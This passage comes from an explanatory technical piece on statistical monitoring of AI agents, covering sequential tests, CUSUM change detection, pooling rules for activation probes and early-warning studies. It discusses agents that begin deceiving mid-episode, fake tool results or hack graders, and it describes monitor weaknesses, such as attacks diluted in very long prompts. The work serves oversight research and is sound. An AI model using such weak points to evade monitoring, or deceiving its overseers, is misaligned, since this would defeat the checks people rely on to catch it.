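The test's average length is the average final total divided by the average change per step. In the bad state, the total ends near 4.55 in 95% of episodes and near −2.99 in the other 5%, which averages 4.18. The total rises by half a nat per step, so the test takes about 8 steps on average, compared with about 6 in the benign state. These averages ignore overshoot, which occurs because the last score usually carries the total a little past the boundary. Overshoot adds about one step to both averages and makes errors rarer than planned. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs 16 steps. Wald and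 Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low has a smaller average length in either state.

This result requires the operator to know both score distributions. If the bad state raised the mean score by 0.5 instead of 1, the total would not drift up or down, and the test would raise an alarm in only about 40% of bad episodes. The lower boundary is also risky in monitoring. An inspector can reasonably stop checking a crate of shells once the sample looks good, because the shells won't change, but an agent that has behaved honestly for six steps may start to deceive at the seventh.

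### Looking at the evidence more than once

An operator might drop the lower boundary and run the fixed-length test after every step, raising an alarm the first time the total exceeds the 1% threshold for that number of steps. Each check has a 1% false-positive rate, but a benign episode in the running example is checked 16 times, which raises the false-positive rate for the whole episode to about 5%. The compounding formula that Gao uses would give 15% for 16 independent checks, but successive checks of a running total share most of their data, so their false alarms tend to occur together. If the episode had no end, a false alarm would be certain, because chance fluctuations in the total eventually exceed any fixed number of standard deviations.

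A result Jean Ville published in 1939 solves this problem. In the benign state, the probability that the running likelihood ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the episode lasts. To keep false alarms to at most 1% of benign episodes, the operator can raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 100. As *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) notes, this limit holds no matter when or how often anyone checks the evidence, whereas an ordinary p-value requires a sample size fixed in advance.

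This is because the likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The ratio starts at 1. In the benign state, the next score x has density f₀(x) and multiplies the ratio by f₁(x)/f₀(x), so the average multiplier is ∫ f₀(x) × [f₁(x)/f₀(x)] dx = ∫ f₁(x) dx = 1. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the average ratio when the monitor stops can't exceed 1. If more than 1% of benign episodes reached a ratio of 100, those episodes alone would push the average above 1.

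Statisticians call a process with this property a test martingale, and a somewhat broader class, e-processes, has the same guarantee. The multiplier at each step only has to use the correct probabilities given all the earlier scores, so the scores don't have to be independent.

The guarantee reduces detection somewhat. In the running example, the ratio reaches 100 within 16 steps in about 85% of bad episodes, while a single check at the end catches 95%. But the alarm usually comes earlier, and the monitor can keep running if the episode continues. Ville's threshold is stricter than necessary for short episodes. For 16-step episodes, a threshold of about 50 would keep false alarms at 1% and catch about 89% of bad episodes.

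### E-valuator

The likelihood ratio requires distributions that nobody knows for a real agent. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio from data. It uses the scores a verifier gives an agent's actions to look for trajectories that will end in a wrong answer. The verifier can be any model that scores each step, so it could be a probe.

The method splits a set of labelled trajectories in two. On the first part, it fits a separate logistic regression for each step t, which predicts from all the scores so far whether the trajectory will succeed. If the predicted probability of success is g and a share π of trajectories succeed, Bayes' rule gives the estimated likelihood ratio

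M = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

It takes the highest value of M in each successful trajectory in the second part and sets the alarm threshold from those maxima, using the same rank-based method that Gao uses for probes. This threshold replaces Ville's 1/α because the estimated ratios may not form a fair game. An overconfident regression can make them grow even in successful trajectories.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on six sets of maths problems and general questions. On HotpotQA, where answering a question takes several facts, they allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful trajectories:

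| Alarm rule | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw probability | 60% | 84% |
| Variant of Ville's threshold, estimated ratios | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Calibrated threshold on the raw score | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator stayed within its limit on all six datasets, while the variant of Ville's threshold exceeded it on four. The calibrated threshold on the raw score also stayed within the limit, but reached less than a third of it on HotpotQA, perhaps because a language model that writes its probabilities as text produces many tied scores. On the MATH dataset, stopping bad trajectories early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the tokens.

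Limits of 30% or 40% make sense when a false alarm only wastes some computation, but they are far too loose for an alarm that blocks a user's task. A 1% limit would require at least 765 successful trajectories in the second part of the data alone, under the split that Sadhuka and colleagues use between the two kinds of error. The method also needs labelled failures to fit the regressions, and these are scarce for deception.

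Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with their own monitor, which applies one calibrated threshold to the raw score. On the maths problems, their monitor caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator, and caught them earlier. The version of E-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two models. E-valuator caught the most cases on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the single threshold caught the most on a dataset with a verifier trained for the purpose.

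The disagreement about speed may come partly from differences in measurement. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches some difficult cases late looks slower than one that misses them. Sadhuka and colleagues average over all failures. Accumulation may also help less here than in the running example, because the verifier rereads the whole trajectory before each score. Its latest score already reflects the earlier steps, so adding the earlier scores counts much of the same evidence twice. Probe readings overlap in the same way, because a language model's activation at one token depends on all the tokens before it.

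### When the readings share an error

Suppose the probe's scores have the same averages and overall spread as before, but a quarter of their variance comes from a bias that stays fixed for the whole episode. An honest discussion of fraud might score 0.5 too high at every step, and a recipe 0.5 too low. A single reading still gives 9% detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

Averaging 16 scores reduces the step-to-step variance from 0.75 to 0.75/16 = 0.047 but leaves the bias variance at 0.25. The average score therefore has a standard deviation of 0.54, instead of the 0.25 it would have if all the noise were independent between steps, and the two states are 1.84 standard deviations apart instead of 4. Detection at a 1% false-positive rate is 31% instead of 95%, and averaging more steps helps very little because the bias remains.

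An operator who didn't know about the bias and used the threshold of 0.58 on the average score would get 14% false alarms, rather than the 1% it gave with independent readings. Ville's guarantee would also fail, because the monitor would be multiplying the wrong ratios. In 16% of benign episodes the bias exceeds 0.5, which is enough to make the monitor's incorrect log likelihood ratio drift upwards, so those episodes will eventually trigger a false alarm if they run long enough. Calibrating on the average scores of whole benign episodes would bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%, but it wouldn't recover the lost detection.

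Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss. If any two of n readings have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent readings. With n = 16 and ρ = 0.25, that is 3.4. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests that build many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the nominal number.

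Measured correlations between automated judgments can be much higher. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge each answer ten times. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the benchmark, the ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Using different judges helps only somewhat. The nine language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) made such correlated errors that they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

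These figures come from models that judge text, so an operator can't use them to determine ρ for a probe's successive readings. The operator can estimate it from benign episodes alone, by comparing the variance of the episode averages with the variance of single scores. In the example, the average of 16 independent scores would have a variance of 1/16, or 0.0625. The actual variance is 0.297, which is 4.75 times as large, so averaging 16 steps reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 3.4 independent scores would.

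Dependence does less damage when an error at one token carries over to the next but fades. Evidence then still accumulates without limit, but more slowly. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring steps and halves with each further step, the operator would need about 48 steps to match 16 independent ones.

### Where in the episode the evidence lies

The running example also assumes that every step of a bad episode is equally suspicious. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied an agent built on Qwen3-14B. When it faced broken tools and missing files, it either admitted the problem or faked a result. They averaged its activations over the steps before it did either, and measured how well a detector could predict which it would do. The average AUROC was 0.512 after the first step, barely better than chance, and 0.80 after ten.

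Accumulation alone can't explain that rise. If each of the ten steps had been as informative as the first, with independent normal errors, the AUROC would have reached only about 0.54. The later activations must have carried a stronger signal. Some of the rise could also come from a change in the sample, since the last figure includes only episodes with at least ten steps before the decision. With eleven steps, most detectors fell back to near chance, which suggests that the results for long episodes are fragile.

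When an agent cheats on a task, the evidence can appear much earlier. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a probe scored agents' trajectories for attempts to exploit the tests that graded them. Deleting actions one at a time showed that about 54% of their total effect on the score came from the first fifth of the trajectory, where agents typically inspected the grading code before exploiting it. A monitor that dropped old scores would have lost much of this evidence by the end, but little from the early steps of Li and colleagues' agent.

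### Pooling rules

A monitor for language models usually has to combine thousands of token scores into one number. An operator who knew where the evidence would appear could add up the log likelihood ratios there and ignore the other tokens. In practice, engineers choose a pooling rule that implies a guess about where the evidence lies.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Signal it suits |
|---|---|---|
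| Mean | Average of all the token scores | Weak but present throughout |
| Maximum | Highest token score | One strongly suspicious token |
| Moving average | Halve the running value, add half the new score, and keep the highest value reached | A few suspicious tokens in a row |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average in any window of fixed length | A passage about as long as the window |
| Attention | Weighted average, with weights that the probe learns to compute from each activation | Relevant tokens scattered through a text of familiar length |
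| MultiMax | Highest score from each of several learned scorers, added together | Several kinds of cue in different places |

The cost of a wrong guess can be large. Take 16 independent steps with the noise of the running example, and three kinds of bad episode. In the first, every score is 1 point higher than in a benign episode. In the second, four scores in a row are 2 points higher, and in the third, a single score is 4 points higher. All three contain 8 nats of evidence on average, so a monitor that knew which steps to use would catch 95% of each at a 1% false-positive rate. Three simple rules do much worse on the kinds of episode they don't suit:

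| Rule | All 16 steps, +1 | Four steps in a row, +2 | One step, +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all steps | 95% | 37% | 9% |
| Highest average of four 4-step blocks | 61% | 88% | 22% |
| Maximum | 19% | 38% | 78% |

The blocks do well in the second column because the four raised scores happen to fill one block. If the scores were split evenly between two blocks, detection would fall to 38%. Rolling windows avoid this problem because a window starts at every position.

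Zhang and colleagues scored each agent transcript by its highest token score, which suits a false report that takes up only one sentence in 16 turns of work. But the threshold must exceed the highest of thousands of token scores in a benign transcript, which may help explain why their detection rate fell steeply under strict limits on false positives.

### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested pooling rules on prompts that contained whole code repositories. The benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, a short request for help with a cyberattack appeared at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Most of the probes had been trained only on short prompts, and the operator's threshold was also set using short prompts.

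| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 scorers | 0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean fails because the code dilutes the attack. The attention probe should be able to give the attack more weight, but its weights are exponentials scaled to add up to 1 over the entire prompt. To receive half the total weight, the tokens of a 100-token request need an advantage in the exponent of about ln 9 = 2.2 in a 1,000-token prompt and about ln 9,000 = 9.1 in a 900,000-token prompt. Short training prompts don't require an advantage that large. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long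 prompts, but in their results it raises no false alarms and misses 88% of attacks.

Rules based on a maximum have the opposite weakness, because false alarms become more likely as a text gets longer. If token scores were independent, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign 1,000-token prompts would flag almost every benign 900,000-token prompt. Real scores depend on one another, and the false-alarm rates in the table vary widely, but false alarms still increase with length. The moving average behaves more like a maximum than a mean because it depends mostly on the last few tokens. With a weight of one half on each new token, it smooths noise only as much as an average of three tokens would.

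The maximum of rolling means is a compromise, with ten-token windows short enough that surrounding code can't mask an attack and long enough that one odd token can't easily raise an alarm alone. Kramár and colleagues chose a version that weights the tokens in each window by attention. On long prompts, it did nearly as well as an attention probe trained on such prompts, without the 22-fold increase in training cost.

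Each probe used one threshold for prompts of every length, so an 82% false-alarm rate with no missed attacks may partly mean that the threshold was too low for long prompts. The table therefore doesn't prove that the MultiMax probes rank long prompts badly. Separate thresholds for different lengths might make some of these probes usable, but setting them would require benign calibration data at each length, which takes a lot of compute to process when one prompt has a million tokens.

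### Requiring several pieces of evidence

Probes that rely on the highest scores tend to react to vocabulary. If a biologist's benign question names a dangerous pathogen, one very high score can outweigh the harmless rest of the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) presents a probe designed to require evidence from several parts of the text. The probe reads each exchange as the model generates it and mainly targets requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

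The probe averages the token scores over every window of 16 consecutive tokens. In training, the score for an exchange is the average of its eight highest window scores. The training loss combines the usual cross-entropy with a term that penalises benign exchanges in which the scores of the suspicious windows vary a lot, which discourages isolated spikes. In use, the probe smooths the window scores with a slow moving average.

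At a 1% false-positive rate, He and colleagues report a 35.55% relative increase in detection rate over strong earlier streaming probes. If an earlier probe caught 60%, the same relative increase would bring that to about 81%. The baseline's AUROC was already 97.4%, which left little room for improvement on that measure.

They also tested the two parts of the method separately on chemical-weapons requests, using AUROC with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives strict thresholds more weight. On Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier sliding-window probe scored 78.9%, averaging the eight highest windows raised this to 81.0%, and the variance penalty raised it to 81.7%. The order was the same on two other models. The Llama results varied by two to three points between runs, so the penalty's contribution is uncertain. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well removed the benefit,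 probably because a real attack can have a request in one place and a follow-up in another.

Requiring several windows doesn't guarantee several independent pieces of evidence. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token raises the scores of 16 windows and can fill all eight places by itself. Windows that didn't overlap would test more directly for separate evidence. The variance penalty works against isolated spikes, and training on eight windows may have other advantages, but the experiment doesn't show that the trained probe needs eight independent signs of harm.

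On short, general high-stakes conversations of about 300 tokens, the new probe improved only slightly on the earlier sliding-window probe and trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points. He and colleagues found that the new probe still raises false alarms in long professional discussions full of technical terms. These discussions raise the score in window after window, as a fixed bias does, so requiring high scores in more windows gives little protection.

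## Detecting the moment a hidden state changes

The tests in the previous section are for episodes that are either benign or bad from beginning to end. But an agent might work honestly for 300 steps and start to deceive at the 301st. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change and rarely before it, without knowing when or whether the change will come. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

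A running total of log likelihood ratios is slow to detect a change after a long benign period. In the running example, each benign step lowers the total by half a nat on average, so after 300 benign steps it is near −150. Each bad step raises it by half a nat on average, so the agent could deceive for about 300 steps before the total got back to zero.

### Page's CUSUM rule

Page's 1954 scheme, now known as CUSUM (for cumulative sum), keeps the total from falling below zero:

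S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t)))

where S₀ = 0, x_t is the score at step t, and f₁ and f₀ are its densities in the bad and benign states. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. A long benign stretch no longer builds up a debt that the bad steps have to repay.

In the running example, the log likelihood ratio of a score x is x − 1/2. With six made-up scores and a threshold of 3, the rule works like this:

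| Step | Score | Log likelihood ratio | Plain total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at step 6, while the plain total is still at 1.9 because the first two steps lowered it to −1.7. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the CUSUM value is the plain total minus the lowest point it has reached, here 1.9 − (−1.7) = 3.6. This is also the largest log likelihood ratio that any choice of start time for the bad state would give. The last reset to zero therefore estimates when the change happened, here between steps 2 and 3. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs a CUSUM on the model's uncertainty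 about each token and uses this estimate to find where an adversarial suffix begins in a prompt.

A threshold of 3 would cause a false alarm about every 120 benign steps. The next table compares CUSUM with a threshold on single scores, the rule used in the factory control charts of the 1920s. The delays are averages for the running example, with CUSUM starting at zero.

| Benign steps between false alarms | Delay, single scores | CUSUM threshold | Delay, CUSUM |
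|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 steps | 2.8 | 6 steps |
| 1,000 | 55 steps | 5.1 | 10 steps |
| 10,000 | 305 steps | 7.4 | 15 steps |

Xie and colleagues note that, for a given rate of false alarms, the single-score rule has the highest probability of catching the change at the step where it occurs. This advantage could matter if one bad step can do irreversible damage, but with a probe this weak and one false alarm per 10,000 steps, that probability is only 0.3%.

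CUSUM doesn't limit the probability that a benign episode ever raises an alarm, as Ville's guarantee does. If a benign episode never ended, CUSUM would eventually raise a false alarm, so its users limit how often false alarms occur instead. If false alarms are 10,000 steps apart on average, just under 1% of benign 100-step tasks would raise one. An operator who distrusts the assumed score distributions can calibrate h by taking the highest CUSUM value in each benign task and applying the rank-based method that Gao uses for probes.

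### How fast an alarm can be

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple rules that become optimal as false alarms become rarer. The accompanying lower bound on the detection delay is approximately

delay ≥ ln(average run length) / KL divergence

On average, each bad step adds evidence equal to the KL divergence, and the monitor needs about ln(average run length) nats to raise an alarm within its false-alarm limit. In the running example, a limit of one false alarm per 10,000 steps requires ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, which takes about 18 steps at half a nat per step. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.6 steps. A probe that separated the means by 2 instead of 1 would supply 2 nats per step and cut the delay from 18 steps to fewer than 5.

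CUSUM's 15-step delay in the table is below this lower bound because the formula is asymptotic and leaves out a constant, about −3.4 steps in the running example. The omission hardly matters when the delay is hundreds of steps, but it can matter a lot when the delay is short.

No rule has the shortest delay for every possible change point. For example, a monitor that always raises an alarm at step 500 has no delay if the change happens at that step. Statisticians therefore have to choose how to measure delay before they can call a rule optimal. Lorden used the average delay in the worst case, where the change point and the benign scores before it are the ones that make that average longest. For CUSUM, the worst case occurs when its value is zero at the start of the bad state.

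Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal, meaning that no other rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. Earlier work had shown only that it was asymptotically optimal. Page had not been aiming for optimality; according to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), the early quality-control statisticians wanted schemes that worked well and were easy to use, and the theory came later.

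Lorden's criterion is pessimistic because it takes the worst case over both the benign scores and the timing of the change. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* instead averages over the benign scores, counting only cases with no earlier false alarm. CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this measure too, so the choice of criterion makes little practical difference when false alarms are rare.

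The optimality results depend on knowing both score distributions. Suppose the operator expects the bad state to raise the mean score by 1, but it raises it by only 0.5. The CUSUM value then has no upward drift in the bad state and reaches a threshold of 7.4 only by chance, after about 73 steps on average. A CUSUM designed for the smaller shift would take about 49 steps with the same rate of false alarms. If the size of the shift is unknown, the monitor can use the size that best fits the scores so far, or average over many sizes. Xie and colleagues point out that neither method generally allows the one-line update that is the reason CUSUM takes so little computation.

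When scores depend on one another, each likelihood ratio has to be conditional on all the earlier scores, and the average evidence per step from these ratios replaces the KL divergence in the formula. Estimating these conditional ratios for probe readings is much harder than estimating two fixed score distributions.

### Shiryaev's Bayesian version

Lorden's approach treats the change point as fixed but unknown. Albert Shiryaev's earlier formulation, from 1963, gives it a probability distribution: at each benign step, the bad state begins with probability ρ. The monitor keeps track of the probability p that the change has already happened. Before reading the next score, it allows for a change at that step,

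q = p + (1 − p)ρ

and then updates on the score's likelihood ratio L by Bayes' rule:

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

Shiryaev's procedure raises an alarm when p exceeds a fixed level. With ρ = 1%, the six scores in the first table give p = 0.9%, 0.4%, 2%, 10%, 13% and 48%. A CUSUM with a threshold of 3 raises an alarm at the sixth step, when by Shiryaev's calculation the agent is still slightly more likely to be benign than not.

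Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay of any rule that keeps the probability of an alarm before the change within a given limit. In this model the change always comes eventually, so that probability is also the share of alarms that are false. CUSUM controls how often false alarms occur, which doesn't determine that share. An operator deciding whether an alarm justifies interrupting a user will usually care more about the share of alarms that are false.

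But the share of false alarms depends on ρ, and nobody knows how often a deployed model starts to deceive. With ρ = 1%, the change comes after about 100 steps on average, so a rule under which 1% of alarms are false raises about one false alarm per 10,000 benign steps. If the true ρ is 0.1%, the agent spends ten times as long in the benign state, and about 9% of alarms would be false under the same rule and threshold. The number of benign steps between false alarms would hardly change, because it depends only on the benign scores. CUSUM is therefore safer when ρ is a guess.

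As ρ approaches zero, Shiryaev's rule becomes the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible start points, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. Shiryaev-Roberts is also asymptotically optimal. These rules assume that the bad state never ends once it begins, but a hidden Markov chain can relax that assumption.

### The onset of a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to single responses, using RAGTruth, a collection of language model answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. Of the 2,700 answers in the test set, 943 contained at least one such passage. The monitor uses 33 features per token, including text statistics, the language model's probabilities for its own tokens, and the output of a second model that classifies whether one text supports another. None of these features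 are activations, so the results apply to probes only by analogy.

In the training answers, a faithful token had a 0.44% chance of being followed by a hallucinated one, and a hallucinated token had a 90.7% chance of being followed by another. A Markov chain with only these two probabilities described the labels almost as well as chains with longer memory. Itkin estimated the KL divergence between the features of hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5 nats. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, this gives a minimum detection delay of ln 100 / 3.5 = 1.3 tokens.

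Actual detectors were much slower at the same false-alarm rate:

| Detector | Average delay, onsets caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, threshold on its output | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent network reads the features in order and keeps a memory of earlier tokens, so it can learn to accumulate evidence without an explicit sum. Its two versions take 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onsets they catch, but they miss most onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

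These figures come from a generous limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens. The answers average about 120 tokens, so this limit allows more than one false alarm per faithful answer. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 answers would require a rate of around one in 10,000 tokens.

Itkin blames the low catch rate on the difficulty of the task under a tight false-alarm limit, but the scoring method may be partly responsible because it counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. If false alarms occur at random, on average once every 100 tokens, there is an even chance that one will come before an onset 70 tokens into the answer. The recurrent network with CUSUM caught more onsets when its false-alarm limit was stricter: 19% at one per 50 tokens, 24% at one per 100 and 32% at one per 200. If missed signals were the only problem, a stricter limit would have lowered the catch rate.

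The delays are also long compared with the hallucinations. A hallucinated passage has a 90.7% chance of continuing at each token, so passages last 11 tokens on average, and only about a third last longer. A monitor with a delay of 11.5 tokens will often raise its alarm after the passage has ended. The alarm could still prompt a correction, but it would rarely keep the falsehood from the reader. The theory behind the 1.3-token minimum assumes that the bad state lasts long enough for evidence to build up, an assumption that is doubtful for such short passages.

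### Where the improvement came from

The recurrent network with CUSUM detected the change 19.3 tokens sooner than the linear classifier. Itkin divided this gain into three parts by adding one improvement at a time. Replacing the linear classifier with boosted trees, which still judge each token separately, cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, so about two thirds of the gain came from a better score. Accumulating the trees' scores with a CUSUM cut another 4.5 tokens, about a quarter of the gain. Replacing the trees with the recurrent network cut a further 1.9 tokens, which was within the margin of error.

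This division uses only the onsets that each detector caught. The trees alone caught 40% of onsets and the recurrent CUSUM caught 24%, so part of the apparent gain in speed could come from missing the slow, difficult cases. Still, the gain from accumulation was similar when Itkin retrained the detectors from five random starting points. That gain is much smaller than in the running example, perhaps because neighbouring tokens provide much of the same evidence.

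Itkin traces the gap between 11.5 tokens and the 1.3-token minimum to two causes. The recurrent network's score provides only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats per token that the features seem to contain, which raises the predicted delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two comes from the strong correlation between successive scores, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

The minimum of 1.3 tokens is a rough figure. A different estimate of the KL divergence, 2.8 nats, gives 1.6 tokens. Itkin adds that 1.3 tokens is optimistic because consecutive tokens are correlated, so each one carries less new evidence than the formula assumes. The formula also introduces error by omitting a constant, which in the running example accounts for a third of the predicted delay at one false alarm per 100 steps.

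### Why rescaling the score cannot shorten the delay

Recalibrating an overconfident or underconfident probe by multiplying every log-odds score by the same factor does not make CUSUM detect a change any sooner at a given false-alarm rate. If every increment doubles, so does every value of S_t. The operator then has to double the threshold h to keep the same false-alarm rate, and the alarms come at the same steps as before.

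Itkin derives a formula that makes this visible. Suppose the scores are roughly normal, with a mean gap of 2m between the two states and a standard deviation of σ in the benign state, and the operator subtracts the midpoint between the two means from each score before adding it up. The useful evidence per step is then

I = 2m²/σ²

and the delay is about ln(average run length) / I. Doubling the scores doubles both m and σ, so I stays the same. In the running example, m = 0.5 and σ = 1, which gives I = 0.5, the full KL divergence. In general, I can't exceed the KL divergence, and it reaches that limit only when the score is the log likelihood ratio, apart from a change of scale and a constant.

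Bending the scale without changing the order of the scores leaves alarms on single scores unchanged, but it can affect CUSUM, which adds the scores up and so depends on how much evidence a score of 3 represents compared with a score of 1. Itkin tried the order-preserving transformation that best fitted the labels, and the evidence rate rose by 12%, from 0.78 to 0.87 nats. That would shorten the predicted delay by only about half a token.

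Two attempts to improve the score itself also failed. Itkin had the language model answer each question five more times and added a feature measuring how much those answers contradicted the original. The feature added an estimated 0.83 nats of information, but the retrained detector was no faster. Penalising variation among the benign scores during training reduced σ, but m shrank in proportion. Itkin suggests activation probes as one source of better features, but these would require access to the model's internals.

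### Classifying, detecting and warning

An alarm 11 tokens after the onset comes too late to prevent the failure from starting. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, separate three tasks that a monitor might perform:

- classifying a finished response as good or bad
- detecting a failure while it is under way
- warning before the failure begins.

Only an alarm raised before the failure leaves time to stop or redirect the model before it produces any bad text. Classical change-detection theory doesn't cover such warnings, because it counts any alarm before the change as false. An early warning is possible only if something else in the model changes before the failure begins.

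In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for a precursor to repetition loops, in which a reasoning model repeats the same sentences without reaching an answer. They averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe to tell looping sentences from normal ones. Its AUROC was at least 0.998 in the two models they examined. They then ran a CUSUM on the probe's scores to predict loops before the text began to repeat, which was less reliable. Across eight models, this method caught 64% to 76% of loops early, by about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens on average, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

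Duan and colleagues subtract the average benign score from each reading, which may have contributed to the false alarms. The usual CUSUM subtracts a value halfway between the benign and bad averages, so the sum tends to drift downwards in the benign state. Their sum has no such drift and can rise by chance. In the running example, a threshold of 7.4 would then give a false alarm about every 73 steps instead of every 10,000. Restoring the original rate would require a threshold of about 99, which would increase the detection delay from 15 steps to about 100. Duan and colleagues reduced false alarms by waiting until the sum had stayed above the threshold for several sentences. Without this condition, the false-positive rate was 40% to 62%.

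De Negri and colleagues tested warnings more systematically, with a protocol called PREWARN. It sets each monitor's threshold on separate data to meet a chosen error limit, then compares the time of every alarm with the labelled onset of the failure. They too studied repetition loops, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Apertus, Llama and Mistral). Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with up to 4,096 tokens per answer. Another language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every loop in the test data. Unlike Duan and colleagues, they kept loops at their natural rate, which was between 3% and 9% of answers on the main test set.

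Linear probes were trained to react from 256 tokens before the onset. For Apertus, the AUROC stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the probe read. But the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as large a share of those 256 tokens as the probe at the worst layer. An operator who chose a layer by AUROC would have had little idea which one gave useful warnings.

AUROC was high partly because every looping answer ran to the token limit. A rule that flagged only the last token of an answer that reached the limit had an AUROC of 0.999, though by then the loop had used every available token. Even random alarms had an AUROC of about 0.89, since longer answers gave them more chances to occur. When De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by AUROC, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with the probes' ranking by coverage of the pre-onset tokens in the test data. Ranking the probes by that coverage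 on separate validation data instead gave a correlation of 0.94.

The probes' timing varied between models. These results use a threshold that about 5% of healthy answers exceed:

| Model | First alarm before onset | Same, random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66% of flagged loops | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

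The table covers probes that read the model's ordinary activations. De Negri and colleagues also trained small additional weights in the layers below the probe, which requires a second pass through those layers. Across both kinds of probe, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens early on Apertus and Llama, and 44 to 108 tokens late on Mistral. The extra weights more than doubled the share of pre-onset tokens the probe flagged, but hardly changed how often the first alarm came before the onset. Many of the extra flags fell long before the loop or in answers that already had an early alarm.

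The Apertus probe raised an alarm on every loop, and about 3% of answers looped. Stopping every answer at its first alarm would interrupt between two and three healthy answers for each loop prevented. That might be acceptable when an interruption only means generating the answer again.

The probes' warnings may partly reflect the length of the answer. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after the point where most healthy answers had ended, so a probe that picked up on length would have an advantage. The ordinary probes also did worse on prompts from two sources not used in training. False alarms stayed below 1%, but the first alarm came before the onset in only 20% of flagged loops for Llama and 12% for Mistral. The Llama probe gave early warnings on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it mostly detected loops that had already begun.

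The timing also depends on how researchers define the onset. De Negri and colleagues place it at the first token of the passage that later repeats. A rule based only on the text can't detect the repetition until the passage starts to repeat. If they had placed the onset at the first repeat, every alarm would have counted as earlier. This would have changed the number of tokens of warning more than the comparison between probes.

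Warnings are similarly difficult to evaluate in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in hospital patients. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had begun tests or treatment. The last figure is slightly worse than chance, which suggests the model was partly responding to the clinicians' suspicions.

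### Monitoring a whole service

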